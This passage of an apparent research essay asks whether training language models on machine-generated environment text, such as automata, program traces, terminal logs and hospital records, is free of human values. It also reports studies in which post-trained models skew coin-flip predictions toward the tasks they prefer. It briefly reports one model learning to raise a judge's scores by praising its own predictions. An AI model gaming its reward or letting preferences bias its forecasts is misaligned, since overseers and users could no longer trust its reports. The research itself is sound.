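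Lee and colleagues also looked for induction heads, parts of attention layers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieve what came after it. A model could use one to predict the file name that `wc` repeats in its output. They tested for the first half of this skill, finding the right place to look, and counted 22 times as many heads that could do it in automata-trained models as in models with random weights. Finding and continuing a pattern seems as close to value-free as any skill a model could learn, since it works equally well on a table of rainfall and a threatening letter. How the model uses the skill then depends on the text it is given next.

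The first stage nevertheless had a lasting effect. Even after billions of tokens of human text, the model first trained on automata attended to nearby tokens in its early layers and distant ones in its later layers, while the model without a first stage did the reverse. If a stage with no human content can permanently change how a model processes text, the lack of human content alone does not guarantee that the model's later behaviour will be unaffected.

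In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) obtained similar benefits from even simpler material. Their programs generate sequences of at most 128 tokens, in which the model has to sort a random list, remove duplicates from it, or keep brackets balanced. They first tested what small models learn from each exercise. In one test, the model reads 30 pairs of symbols and then has to recall the partner of one symbol. Accuracy was 10 per cent without a first stage of training and 98 per cent after training on balanced brackets. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to remember which one opened, which may be why the exercise improves recall.

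In one control, they shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, which kept the same symbols but destroyed their order, and performance fell to that of a model without a first stage. In another, they trained on intact sequences and then shuffled the learned weights within each layer, and accuracy also dropped sharply. The benefit therefore depends on the structure of the data and the precise arrangement of the weights, not merely on a warm-up that brings the weights to a convenient size.

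Jiang and colleagues found that, in larger models, adding 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of data that no one wrote was enough to improve on standard pretraining. A model trained on this data first needed only 55 per cent of the usual web text to reach the same loss, 67 per cent of the usual code, and 86 per cent of the usual mathematics. They disagree with Lee and colleagues about which layers hold the useful part of what the model learns from this data. Jiang and colleagues found that attention layers mattered most for pure code, but MLP layers mattered more for natural language. The two groups used different data, which may account for the difference. Until someone resolves it, nobody can identify one type of layer as the place where a model stores what it learned from data that no one wrote.

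Even these sequences depend partly on human choices. Lee and colleagues found that automata of medium complexity helped most with code and more complex ones helped most with web text, in line with how well gzip compresses each kind of human writing. Their choice of which random rules to keep therefore reflects the texts they wanted the model to learn later. This human influence is much weaker than a researcher's decision to delete a file.

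### Records of running programs

A model can learn something useful from data generated by automata, which has no human content, but most environment text describes systems that people use. In *CWM*, Meta FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained a 32-billion-weight model called Code World Model on a large amount of such text. This training came between pretraining and post-training and used records of the Python interpreter running code and of agents working in isolated virtual computers.

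Suppose a program contains these lines:

```
total = 0
for x in [4, 1, 2]:
    total = total + x
```

In the execution trace, `total` starts at 0 and becomes 4, then 5, then 7. A person wrote the program and chose the numbers in the list, but once the program starts, the rules of Python determine every value. People seldom publish these intermediate values with their code, so a model has to infer them unless its training data includes traces.

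*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict environments through text, explains that Meta's Code World Model learns to predict a program's complete result, including what it prints, what it returns and how it ends. The survey notes that records of these results are easy to produce in large numbers, but that the method works only for code that a computer can run. Meta's team reports that the model can simulate Python step by step, and describes its results on using this ability in programming as first steps. Because the model was also trained with reinforcement learning on programming, mathematics and software engineering, its final skill reflects all these stages.

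### From predicting outputs to choosing actions

Qwen Team separated prediction from action more cleanly. They started with a model that had already been through pretraining and general fine-tuning, then trained it with reinforcement learning on a single task. The model reads a description of a computer system, a record of earlier actions and outputs, and one new action, then reasons in writing and predicts what the system will return. During this training, it never chooses an action and is never rewarded for completing a user's task.

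Another language model compares each prediction with the real output and gives it one to five points each for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. For some of the data, a program also checks whether the prediction is correct. Qwen Team combined the two signals in a ratio of nine to one. They then tested the trained model as an agent, without further training, on tasks that require many actions in a row.

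| Benchmark | Type of task | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work in a terminal | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software problems | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software problems | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch | Collecting facts from the web | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval | Everyday digital chores | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| BFCL v4 | Calling software functions | 62.3 | 71.3 |

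Qwen Team considers the last two benchmarks in the table unlike anything in the training data, which included terminals, software projects and web searches. The model's improvement on those benchmarks suggests that it learned more than how particular programs behave.

Qwen Team attribute the gains to better foresight. They looked for explicit predictions of what the computer would return next in the reasoning that the model wrote while working in a terminal. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9 per cent before the training to 78.3 per cent afterwards. One task was to set up a mailing list on a server that kept rejecting messages because it did not recognise the recipient. The original model expected the server to look up a message's route before checking whether the recipient existed, and it kept changing the routing settings until it ran out of time. The trained model predicted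 that the check would come first, added the list's addresses to the table of known recipients, and solved the task.

This example also shows how hard it is to attribute the ability to environment text. The order in which a mail server performs its checks is the kind of fact people explain in manuals and forum posts, and the model had already been trained on a great deal of human text. Learning to predict environment text may have taught it the fact or taught it to recall the fact at the right moment.

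The proof that the best forecast does not depend on wishes applies to the log loss used in ordinary pretraining. The reward here comes mostly from a judge's ratings of quality, so that argument for neutrality does not cover it, and the model at one point learned to raise its scores by praising its own predictions. Qwen Team also compare the trained model only with its starting point, so some of the gains in the table may come from practice in reasoning before an answer, whatever the answer is about. In the household game that Che and colleagues used, agents improved almost as much when a coin toss decided the rewards for their predictions.

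### Does the output have to be true?

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) ran controls of this kind in *Don't Mask the Environment*, using the ordinary log loss and raw terminal output. They used 50,000 terminal sessions produced by another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, in which about 45 per cent of the tokens are terminal output. They trained several versions of the same starting model, varying which tokens counted towards the loss, and for two of them replaced the terminal output with something else. The table gives the share of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks that each version solved in a single attempt.

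| Training | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| Actions only | 9.2 |
| Actions and true output | 7.9 |
| Actions and output from other sessions | 3.7 |
| Actions and unrelated computer logs | 7.9 |
| True output only | 0.0 |

The model trained only to predict output solved no tasks, which is worse than the model that received no training. The same happened when Zhang and colleagues first trained a model to act and then trained it only to predict output. A badly formatted reply counts as a failure, so these models may have learned a good deal about terminals but become less likely to issue commands.

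This seems to conflict with Shrivastava and colleagues' finding that agents mostly improved when trained on terminal output alone. But those agents learned from their own sessions, for at most 100 steps and at a tenth of the peak learning rate that Zhang and colleagues used. For two of the three sets of tasks on which the agents improved, Shrivastava and colleagues also had to discard sessions with invalid commands, because otherwise the model tended to learn about its own failures. Apparently, a small amount of training on environment prediction can improve an agent that already knows how to act, while a large amount can destroy the ability to act.

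Output from the wrong session was harmful, unlike the mismatched outcomes in the household game. Each command came with a plausible reply to a different command, so the model may have learned false connections between commands and replies. Unrelated logs did not cause this harm, perhaps because the model could easily detect that they were irrelevant. At this stage, true output was no more useful than irrelevant output and slightly worse than no output.

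The benefit of true output appeared only after a further stage of reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. Among the smaller models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the version trained on actions and output solved 7.2 per cent of tasks in one attempt, compared with 5.6 per cent for the version trained on actions only. Among the larger models, the version trained on both did slightly worse with one attempt but solved 27.0 per cent of tasks at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 23.6 per cent. That last gap is slightly less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues report no reinforcement learning for the versions trained on false or unrelated output, so it is unclear whether the benefit depends on the output being true.

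They also measured the cosine of the angle between the action and output gradients. It was 0.83 in the original model, so training on either kind of token changed the model in largely the same way. Within 10 to 20 training steps it fell to about zero, meaning the gradients were nearly perpendicular. Even so, a model trained only on actions ended up predicting terminal output worse than it had at the start, perhaps because small effects add up over hundreds of steps.

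The order of training may also matter. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) first trained models to predict the responses of two text games, one about household chores and one about science experiments. They then taught the models to act, and finally used reinforcement learning. These models succeeded more often at both games than models that skipped the prediction stage. Zhang and colleagues tried the same order with terminals and found no clear advantage over training on actions alone. The games have a small set of rules that a model can learn almost completely, and after fine-tuning over 98 per cent of predictions were exactly right. A terminal, by contrast, gives access to nearly everything a computer can do.

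What a model learns about an environment also depends on who acts in its training data. Li and colleagues recorded most of their training sessions with GPT-4o as the player. To test the resulting simulation of the science game, they had other agents play in it, then replayed those actions in the real game. For the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the replayed actions succeeded about half as often as its direct play in the real game. When the researchers trained on the same number of sessions from four different agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini, this ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81. A competent player rarely makes clumsy moves, so records of its play show little about what happens after such moves.

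### Abilities without measured dispositions

None of these figures measures how much of a finished model's ability comes from data no one wrote. In the experiments with automata and procedural data, the models were trained on human text afterwards, and a model trained only on automata could not have written English. The models in the experiments with terminals and other computer systems had already been trained on human text. The results show that data no one wrote can make learning from human text more efficient and can improve agents that already understand human requests, but not that a model can acquire general competence without human text.

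These studies also provide little evidence about dispositions, because their tests measure how well models predict text or complete tasks. Lee and colleagues come closest to measuring a disposition, though by accident. Their version of BigBench-Lite includes a test of whether a model falls back on social stereotypes when a question does not contain enough information to answer it. But they report only the average over eleven tasks, and they had fine-tuned the models on training examples from the benchmark. This is a missed opportunity, because one of their reasons for looking beyond natural language is that it contains human biases. They hope eventually to pretrain models entirely on clean synthetic data and add meaning with a small, carefully chosen collection of human text.

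Qwen Team report one score that relates to restraint. The model's score in the hallucination category of BFCL v4 rose from 82.3 to 84.4 per cent after its training in prediction. That is a small change on a narrow test, and the test concerns reliability with software more than the treatment of people.

The experiments of Zhang and colleagues offer the clearest evidence of a changed tendency. After reinforcement learning, agents that had also trained on terminal output were about as decisive as the others in choosing which command to run, but they varied details such as options and file paths more. In one task, such an agent tried virtual machine settings one at a time until it found a memory configuration that worked. Making the other agents choose more randomly did not give them the same advantage. A stable inclination to try variations counts as a disposition, but it concerns working style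 and is little evidence of whether a model is honest or cautious.

Researchers could answer that question with a small change to Lee and colleagues' design. It already includes pairs of models that differ only in whether their training began with automata, with four random starts for each version. Researchers would need to give both versions the same post-training to turn them into assistants, then compare how they respond to, say, a user who asks for help with a lie. The existing models may be too small for the results to mean much, since they solve about one school mathematics problem in 25 at the first attempt. The same comparison with larger models would directly test whether data that no one wrote gives a model any dispositions.

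## Human choices inside logs and tables

Most environment text comes from places where people keep making decisions, unlike the output of a random automaton, which runs without further choices. When a laboratory machine prints a patient's white blood cell count, nobody chooses the digits, but the count is in the hospital's records only because a doctor ordered it for that patient at that hour. Hospital records are therefore a good test of whether environment text is choice-free (independent of people's decisions). Medical researchers have also studied these records closely, because they need to know how much of a record comes from the patient's body and how much from the staff.

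### What doctors measure, and when

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared the two influences. They used 272 types of laboratory test to predict three-year survival among 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals within one year. For each test, they separated the result from the timing of the order, which included the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind.

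For 233 of the 272 tests, whether a doctor ordered the test was itself linked to patients' survival, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and race. Patients who had a test usually had a higher risk of death, but for 22 tests, including cholesterol tests ordered at routine check-ups, they had a lower one. The timing of a test can also matter a lot, as it does for the white blood cell count.

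| When the patient had the test | Result | Alive three years later (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At 4 am | Normal | 85.4 |
| At 4 pm | Too low | 93.0 |
| At 4 pm | Too high | 91.4 |
| Less than a day after the previous test | Normal | 78.9 |
| At least a year after the previous test | Too low | 97.4 |
| At least a year after the previous test | Too high | 95.3 |

A normal blood count taken at 4 am was a worse sign than an abnormal one taken at 4 pm. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, and they seldom repeat a blood count within a day unless they are worried. The hour of the test therefore reflects a doctor's judgment, though it has no effect on the patient's health.

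Agniel and colleagues found that a test's timing predicted survival better than its result for 118 of the 174 tests where timing, result or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. They looked at one test, or one pair of tests, at a time, so a model that reads a whole chart may rely less on timing. Still, learning any pattern that improves the forecast lowers the log loss, so training on such charts favors learning what a blood count at 4 am implies.

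Tests that nobody ordered also carry information. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) describes a sample of 707 patients from one hospital. Every patient had a blood pressure reading, but more than 99 per cent had no result for three specialised tests, probably because no doctor saw a need for them. *Mind the Missing* (2025) reports that a model predicted slightly better when it learned its own marker for "not measured" instead of using a blank, though the gain was small compared with the margin of error.

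Sicker patients also tend to have more data. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, counted the days on which 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia had laboratory results or medication orders. A severely ill group had five times as many days with results as the healthiest group, and nearly seven times as many with orders. A developer who keeps only patients with long records, because long sequences are more useful for training, will therefore have a sicker population than the hospital's.

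Models that generate medical histories reproduce such patterns. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained Delphi-2M, a small relative of GPT-2, on the diagnoses of 402,799 volunteers in the UK Biobank research project. The Biobank combines hospital records, family doctors' records and questionnaires, but some sources are missing for some people, and Delphi-2M learned to use these gaps in its predictions. If someone's history includes any hospital record, the model predicts diseases that appear only in hospital records at ten times the usual rate on average. This is partly because people who have been in hospital tend to be less healthy, and partly because of which files the Biobank managed to link.

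The Biobank also recruited most of its volunteers between the ages of 40 and 70, and its data contain no deaths before recruitment, which distorts the model's estimates of mortality. Most of what Delphi-2M learned does not come from these flaws. When Shmatko and colleagues applied it unchanged to 1.93 million people in Denmark, its accuracy score fell only from 0.69 to 0.67, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

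### Categories, edits and deletions

People choose a table's columns, and their decisions also affect what is recorded in them. Agniel and colleagues point out that the date beside a diabetes code is the day a doctor diagnosed the disease, not the day it began, and that payments for depression screening greatly increased the number of new depression diagnoses. Prices can have a similar effect. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives the example of albumin, an expensive fluid for patients with sepsis. Patients who receive it are likely to get a billing code for sepsis, whereas patients on cheaper fluids get the code only in the worst cases. A study that uses the code to find sepsis patients will therefore compare patients of mixed severity on albumin with very sick patients on cheaper fluids, which makes albumin look better than it is.

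Some categories are official policy. *A New Playbook* traces the US government's standard categories for race and ethnicity, which date from 1977 and changed in 1997 and 2024. Since 1997 people have been able to select more than one race, so the same family may appear differently in tables from 1990 and 2000.

People also revise tables after publication. Freilich and Kesselheim (2025), in *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, describe a dataset on veterans' health care in 2021 that the government published in 2022. On 5 March 2025 its "gender" column became "sex", and nearly two months later the log of changes was still empty. They examined 232 health datasets that federal agencies had edited early that year. According to Galvin (2025), in *Trump officials ‘secretly’ changed US health data in ‘gender ideology’ crackdown*, about half had substantial alterations, 106 had the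 same word change, and agencies acknowledged a change in only 15. It is unclear whether any numbers changed. Even if none did, the new heading misdescribes the question people answered, and some people answer differently depending on which word a survey uses.

Other data are never collected. In *Disappearing Data at the U.S. Federal Government*, Freilich, Price and Kesselheim (2025) cite two American laws, from 1996 and 2003, that blocked data sharing and federal funding for studies of gun violence.

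Deleting data can make a model's forecast look like wishful thinking even when the model has no preference about the outcome. Suppose that 100 data files arrive, 70 complete and 30 short, and that researchers like the one in the terminal session delete 20 of the short ones. Of the 80 files that remain, 87.5 per cent are complete. A model trained on them will give a new file an 87.5 per cent chance of being complete, although the true figure for new arrivals is 70 per cent. The forecast is too high because the researchers' preference for complete files determined which files the model could learn from.

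### How a treatment policy gets into the outcomes

The actions in a record also affect its outcomes. Suppose a hospital has 100 severe cases and 100 mild ones, and its doctors give a drug mainly to the severe ones.

| Patients | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Mild | 20 | 19 (95%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| All | 100 | 67 (67%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |

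The drug helps both groups, yet the totals in the bottom row make it appear to lower survival by 13 percentage points. If the hospital treated everyone, 77.5 per cent would survive, compared with 65 per cent if it treated no one, so the true benefit is 12.5 points.

Different doctors would produce a different table with the same drug and patients. If they treated 20 of the severe patients and 80 of the mild ones, 88 per cent of the treated patients and 50 per cent of the untreated patients would survive. The drug would then seem to raise survival by 38 percentage points. Neither table's totals measure the drug's effect alone, because they also reflect the doctors' decisions about whom to treat.

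A language model trained on the first hospital's records, with severity left out, minimises its log loss by giving a treated patient a 67 per cent chance of survival. That forecast is correct for the hospital's patients and does not depend on whether anyone wants them to live, but it does reflect the doctors' policy.

Real tables contain effects like this. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, modelled deaths among pneumonia patients in a database from 1989. After they adjusted for the other recorded risk factors, a history of asthma was associated with 20 per cent lower odds of death. Asthma does not protect people from pneumonia, and the likely explanation is that doctors treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide which patients could wait for treatment might therefore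 withhold the care that had kept asthmatic patients alive.

Lengerich and colleagues also found a sudden jump in risk when systolic blood pressure fell below 80. A jump at a round number suggests that doctors were following a treatment rule, since the body has no reason to change abruptly there. In one hospital's intensive-care data, collected over three decades, the risk of death rose as blood sodium climbed above the healthy range, then fell beyond 150 units, where doctors gave more water and electrolytes. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. Any accurate model of that data has to learn this pattern, even though it is misleading about the effects of sodium itself.

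### Observing an action and setting it

The two survival figures for treated patients in the invented hospital, 67 and 77.5 per cent, answer different questions. The first is the chance of survival given that we observe a patient receiving the drug. The second is the chance if we set the treatment ourselves, without regard to severity. Statisticians write the second with a "do":

P(survival | treated) = 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.67

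P(survival | do(treated)) = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.775

Both lines use the same survival rates within each group and differ only in the weights. In the first line, 0.8 is the share of severe cases among the patients whom doctors chose to treat. In the second, 0.5 is their share among all patients. A patient's treatment is therefore evidence of how severe the case was, unless the treatment was assigned at random. If the record included severity, a model could learn the four survival rates separately and answer both questions. Without it, no amount of data from this hospital would be enough to calculate the 77.5.

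*From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review of clinical prediction, explains that ordinary forecasting models estimate the first kind of quantity. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model can still estimate the second. They trained a model with 79 million weights to predict the next entry in the intensive-care records of 127,332 patients. It forecast 19 kinds of clinical event about as well as the best of 144 models built specifically for those tasks. The researchers then added a drug order to a patient's record, let the model generate the following hours, and compared these futures with ones in which the drug was not available.

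For patients with high potassium, writing in insulin, a correct treatment, raised the chance of an acceptable next potassium reading by 1.8 percentage points. Writing in potassium chloride, which adds potassium and should make the problem worse, raised the chance by 1.3 points. For patients with low blood pressure, writing in norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, lowered the chance of an acceptable reading by 1.4 points.

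Lyu and colleagues suggest that the model uses an order as evidence of the patient's condition. Doctors start norepinephrine when blood pressure is low and not recovering, so the order is a bad sign. A doctor who gives potassium despite a high potassium reading may have reason to distrust the reading, such as a damaged blood sample, so that order may be a good sign. Both forecasts could be right as predictions of what happens to patients treated by doctors.

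The model had also learned some pharmacology. Insulin raised the predicted risk of dangerously low blood sugar by 3.1 points, while the other drugs tested in the same situation raised it by at most 0.6. Doctors rarely order a drug for its side effects, so an order is weaker evidence about those than about the problem the drug is meant to correct. Pantoprazole, a stomach medicine that should not affect any of these readings within hours, barely changed the forecasts, so the model did not treat every order as a sign of illness. The model learned what drugs do and why doctors order them from the same records, and its forecasts combine the two.

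### When a model takes its own choices as evidence

A related mistake can occur even if all of a model's probabilities are correct. Ortega and colleagues, who used boxes with a prize and a frog to show how an expert's hidden knowledge gets into a record, call it self-delusion. They illustrate it with five slot machines, where one pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others each pay out 25 per cent of the time. An expert who knows the good machine picks it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The model has all these probabilities but no information about which machine is the good one.

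Suppose the model imitates the expert and picks machine 3. If it treats this pick as the expert's, Bayes' rule raises the probability that machine 3 is the good one from 20 to 60 per cent before the machine has paid anything. If the machine then pays nothing, the probability falls only to 33 per cent, still higher than at the start. If the model instead treats the pick as its own, the pick leaves the probability at 20 per cent, and the same failure lowers it to 8 per cent.

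Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. The model that treated its own picks as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs, while the other model found the right one every time. The researchers distinguish this problem, self-delusion, from the ordinary confounding that misleads a reader of the hospital's totals. Self-delusion arises only once a model starts to act and treats its own actions as an expert's.

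A model can mistake its own actions for evidence about its environment, and recordings alone cannot easily correct this error. If the model departs from a recorded session, the recording contains no response to its new action. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training while an expert shows what they would have done at each point. The error matters less when the environment's responses are informative. If a model invents a file name and then takes that name as evidence that the file exists, a "No such file" message from the terminal soon corrects it.

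Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar effect in language models. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. Models did the hundredth addition correctly less often when the history contained more errors, even though a correct addition to a wrong total counted as correct. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reasoned in writing before answering were not affected.

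The researchers think this happens because training on text teaches a model to continue in keeping with what came before, and a page of wrong sums usually comes from someone bad at sums. This resembles self-delusion because the model treats answers attributed to it as evidence about who is writing. The experiment does not rule out other causes, and the result for reasoning models shows that the tendency is not inevitable.

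### Machine output that people typed

Some text that looks like machine output was written by a person, which makes it author text. A tutorial on counting lines might show the command `wc -l students.csv` followed by `100 students.csv` because its writer typed the output from memory and chose a round number. A model that favoured round numbers would do well here, although it did badly on the researcher's 412 rows.

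Tutorials also leave out much of what happens at a real terminal. Their commands usually work the first time, and when one fails, it is usually to teach a lesson. Suppose that one command in five fails in real sessions and one in fifty in tutorials, and that the training data contains equal numbers of commands from each. As with the coin tosses in logs and adventure stories, a model that cannot tell the two apart does best to predict the average failure rate, 11 per cent, which is wrong for both. A larger network would not help if nothing in the text distinguishes them. If the surrounding prose does identify a tutorial, the best forecast is 2 per cent, which reflects what the tutorial's writer chose to show and is of little use to someone who wants to know how a computer behaves.

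Fiction distorts machine output further. In a novel about a doomed spaceship, the ship's log may grow more alarming with each entry and break off when the last crew member dies, whereas most real logs are repetitive and a real failure may come without warning. Scientific papers also contain invented output. One by Ortega and colleagues opens with an imaginary conversation in which a fast-food restaurant's AI keeps offering cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected it twice. A person wrote the machine's lines to illustrate self-delusion, but a model trained on the paper receives them as a transcript. Language models now produce such sample output too.

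Simulated data is a mixed case, because people write the rules and a program then applies them. *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses Synthea, a program that generates records of invented patients. The researchers ran the same population twice from identical starting points, once with drugs for high blood pressure and once without, which no hospital can do with real patients. They therefore knew the treatment's exact effect, which was to lower systolic pressure by 20.48 units. Their model estimated this effect to within about 2 units, even when each patient appeared in only one of the two runs. But the figure describes Synthea's patients, and it applies to real ones only if the people who wrote Synthea's rules represented the drugs' effects correctly.

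### Traces with little human choice in them

The objection that people have shaped the record is much weaker for a plain computational trace. In the running-sum task of Sinha and colleagues, people chose the word list and a computer drew the numbers at random. Once the words, their values and the previous total are given, arithmetic alone determines the next total, whatever someone's reasons for adding.

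In such a trace, the correct prediction is the same whether the model observes an action or sets it. Ortega and colleagues prove that in their box example, a model that can see which box holds the prize predicts the contents correctly whether the expert or the model chose the box. The same holds for a program whose trace shows all its variables. If `x` is 5, then `x + 1` is 6, whether a programmer chose that value or a bug produced it.

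People choose which programs to run, so some inputs are common in the data and others are rare. This affects how well a model learns each part of a rule, but it does not change the rule. GPT-4o's competent play, for example, left few clumsy moves to learn from. But in the hospital, the hidden reason for an action also affects its outcome, and more data of the same kind does not remove the resulting error. Bot logs have the same problem wherever a bot acted on information missing from the log.

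Physical measurements can come close to being free of human choice. A weather station that records the temperature every ten minutes does so on mild days and freezing ones alike. Somebody chose where to put it, but a reading at 4 am doesn't mean anyone was worried about the weather. If a technician switches the station on mainly when a storm is coming, the average wind speed in its records will be too high, even though every reading is accurate. Whether a record is free of human choice therefore depends less on the instrument than on what determines when it runs and which readings are kept.

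### From human records to human dispositions

A model can absorb human choices without acquiring human dispositions. Agniel and colleagues predicted deaths with a statistical formula that adds up a few fitted curves, one of which may represent the hour of a blood test. Doctors' worry about patients at 4 am affects that curve's shape, but that is no reason to think the formula worries about patients. So traces of human judgement in a language model's training data are not enough to show that the model has any leanings.

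Value-neutrality is harder to judge when a model learns to predict actions as well as outcomes. The intensive-care model of Lyu and colleagues generates orders in its simulated futures. In 14 per cent of cases, it orders drugs to raise blood pressure within an hour of a low reading, the same rate as the doctors. If a hospital connected these orders to its pharmacy, the model would treat patients somewhat as those doctors do. The match is worse for other orders, and four of the six that the researchers checked appeared about half as often as in reality, or less. Medication orders were also among the hardest entries to predict, because they depend on decisions that are not yet in the record. The model's first guess was right for 20 per cent of them, compared with 91 per cent for laboratory tests.

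This still does not show whether training on hospital tables would change an assistant's character. Lyu and colleagues' model has a vocabulary of 4,986 medical codes and categories, so it cannot write a sentence or speak as the Assistant.

Researchers who compared assistants trained with and without such tables would also have to separate mistaken beliefs from preferences, since both can lead to the same behaviour. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) attempts this for an agent that moves around a simple grid. It estimates the agent's beliefs about its surroundings, infers its preferences from its choices, and checks whether its actions fit both. A similar test could be used for the invented hospital. An assistant that has learned only the overall survival rates, 67 per cent for treated patients and 80 per cent for untreated ones, may advise against the drug and appear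 indifferent to severe cases. If it changes its advice on seeing the rates broken down by severity, mistaken beliefs caused the original advice. If it accepts those rates and still advises against treating severe patients, the training may have given it a disposition to do so.

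## Whether preferences change predictions of outside events

A fair coin lands heads half the time regardless of what depends on the result, so a coin toss is a simple test of whether a model's preferences affect its predictions. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who tosses a coin to choose between two tasks. The task for heads is to work out the probability of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, and the task for tails is to write a program that calculates how much of a toxic chemical to release into a city's water supply to do the most harm. The message stops just before the user gives the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent.

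In separate tests, Anthropic, which develops Claude, had found that the dice problem was among the model's most preferred tasks and the poisoning program among its least preferred. But a single prompt can't show that this preference caused the result, because the model might write "heads" after any coin toss. Marks and colleagues therefore paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones and ran every pair twice, swapping heads and tails the second time. Across these 50 prompts, the post-trained model gave the preferred outcome a substantially higher probability than the dispreferred one, while its base model typically gave each about 50 per cent.

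Swapping which side of the coin leads to the harmless task separates a bias toward the word "heads" from a bias toward the harmless task, since a model can have both. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.95 when heads leads to the harmless task and 0.45 when tails does. Heads averages 0.70, which shows a bias toward the word, and the harmless task averages (0.95 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.75, which shows a bias toward the outcome. A model that gave heads 0.70 in both cases would average (0.70 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.50 for the harmless task. Its coin predictions would still be wrong, but the error would not come from a preference between the tasks.

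### The same lean in other models

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the experiment on open-weight models. Nguyen paired each of ten harmless tasks with each of ten harmful ones and ran each of the 100 pairs four times, varying the order of the tasks and which side of the coin went with each. Base models stayed close to 50 per cent, although the largest Qwen base model leaned slightly towards harmless tasks. Most post-trained models also leaned that way, and larger ones generally leaned more. One small Gemma model leaned slightly towards harmful tasks, which Nguyen could not explain.

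Nguyen also asked six of the post-trained models, this time as the Assistant, which task in each pair they would rather do. They always chose the harmless one, but with varying confidence. The last column of the table gives the correlation between how strongly a model rejected a harmful task and how far its prediction of the coin flip shifted away from that task, across the ten harmful tasks.

| Post-trained model | Probability of the harmless outcome (%) | Correlation with the Assistant's preference |
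|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 79 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79 | 0.57 |

With only ten harmful tasks per model, most of these correlations could individually be due to chance. But all six are positive, and together they are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The models' coin-flip predictions shift furthest away from the tasks the Assistant most dislikes, as we would expect if its preferences caused the shift.

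Nguyen tested OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, to find out when the lean appears. The lean hardly changed while OLMo 3.1 learned from example replies. It rose sharply during direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies to make the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. A sister model went through the same kinds of training without acquiring the lean. Its pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning, while OLMo 3.1's compared replies to users. The content of the pairs therefore seems to matter more than the training method.

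The OLMo base model leaned more towards the harmless task internally than in its output. Nguyen converted the activity at each layer into a provisional prediction. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is certainty, the lean reached up to 0.31 late in the network, and the last layers reduced it to 0.10. Training on example replies removed most of this hidden lean, but preference training brought it back more strongly, leaving a lean of 0.40 in the output. These figures suggest that something that could contribute to a wishful forecast was present before post-training began. They don't show that the base model's forecasts were wishful, because the model doesn't actually make the provisional predictions.

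### What could cause the lean

The word after "it came up" is the user's report of the toss. A user who didn't want the poisoning program might toss again or lie about the result, so a model that expected decent users could reasonably consider the harmless task more likely. Nguyen doubts that post-training taught the models to expect decent users. Safety training includes many harmful requests, which should make a model expect worse users.

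Nguyen also tested models that other researchers had trained further to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about sports. The users in that training data made ordinary requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on the financial or sports advice reversed the lean, so that it favoured the harmful task, and training on the medical advice removed it. In two Qwen models, the lean shrank but did not reverse. Changing how the Assistant behaves was therefore enough to change the prediction of what a user would report.

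Marks and colleagues offer three explanations for the original result. The network itself may have acquired preferences that mirror the Assistant's. It may have learned to continue any text as a story in which events go the way the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may have leaked into the user's words, as defenders of the operating system view can argue. Nguyen's results do not show whether a character's traits have leaked or the predictor itself has become biased.

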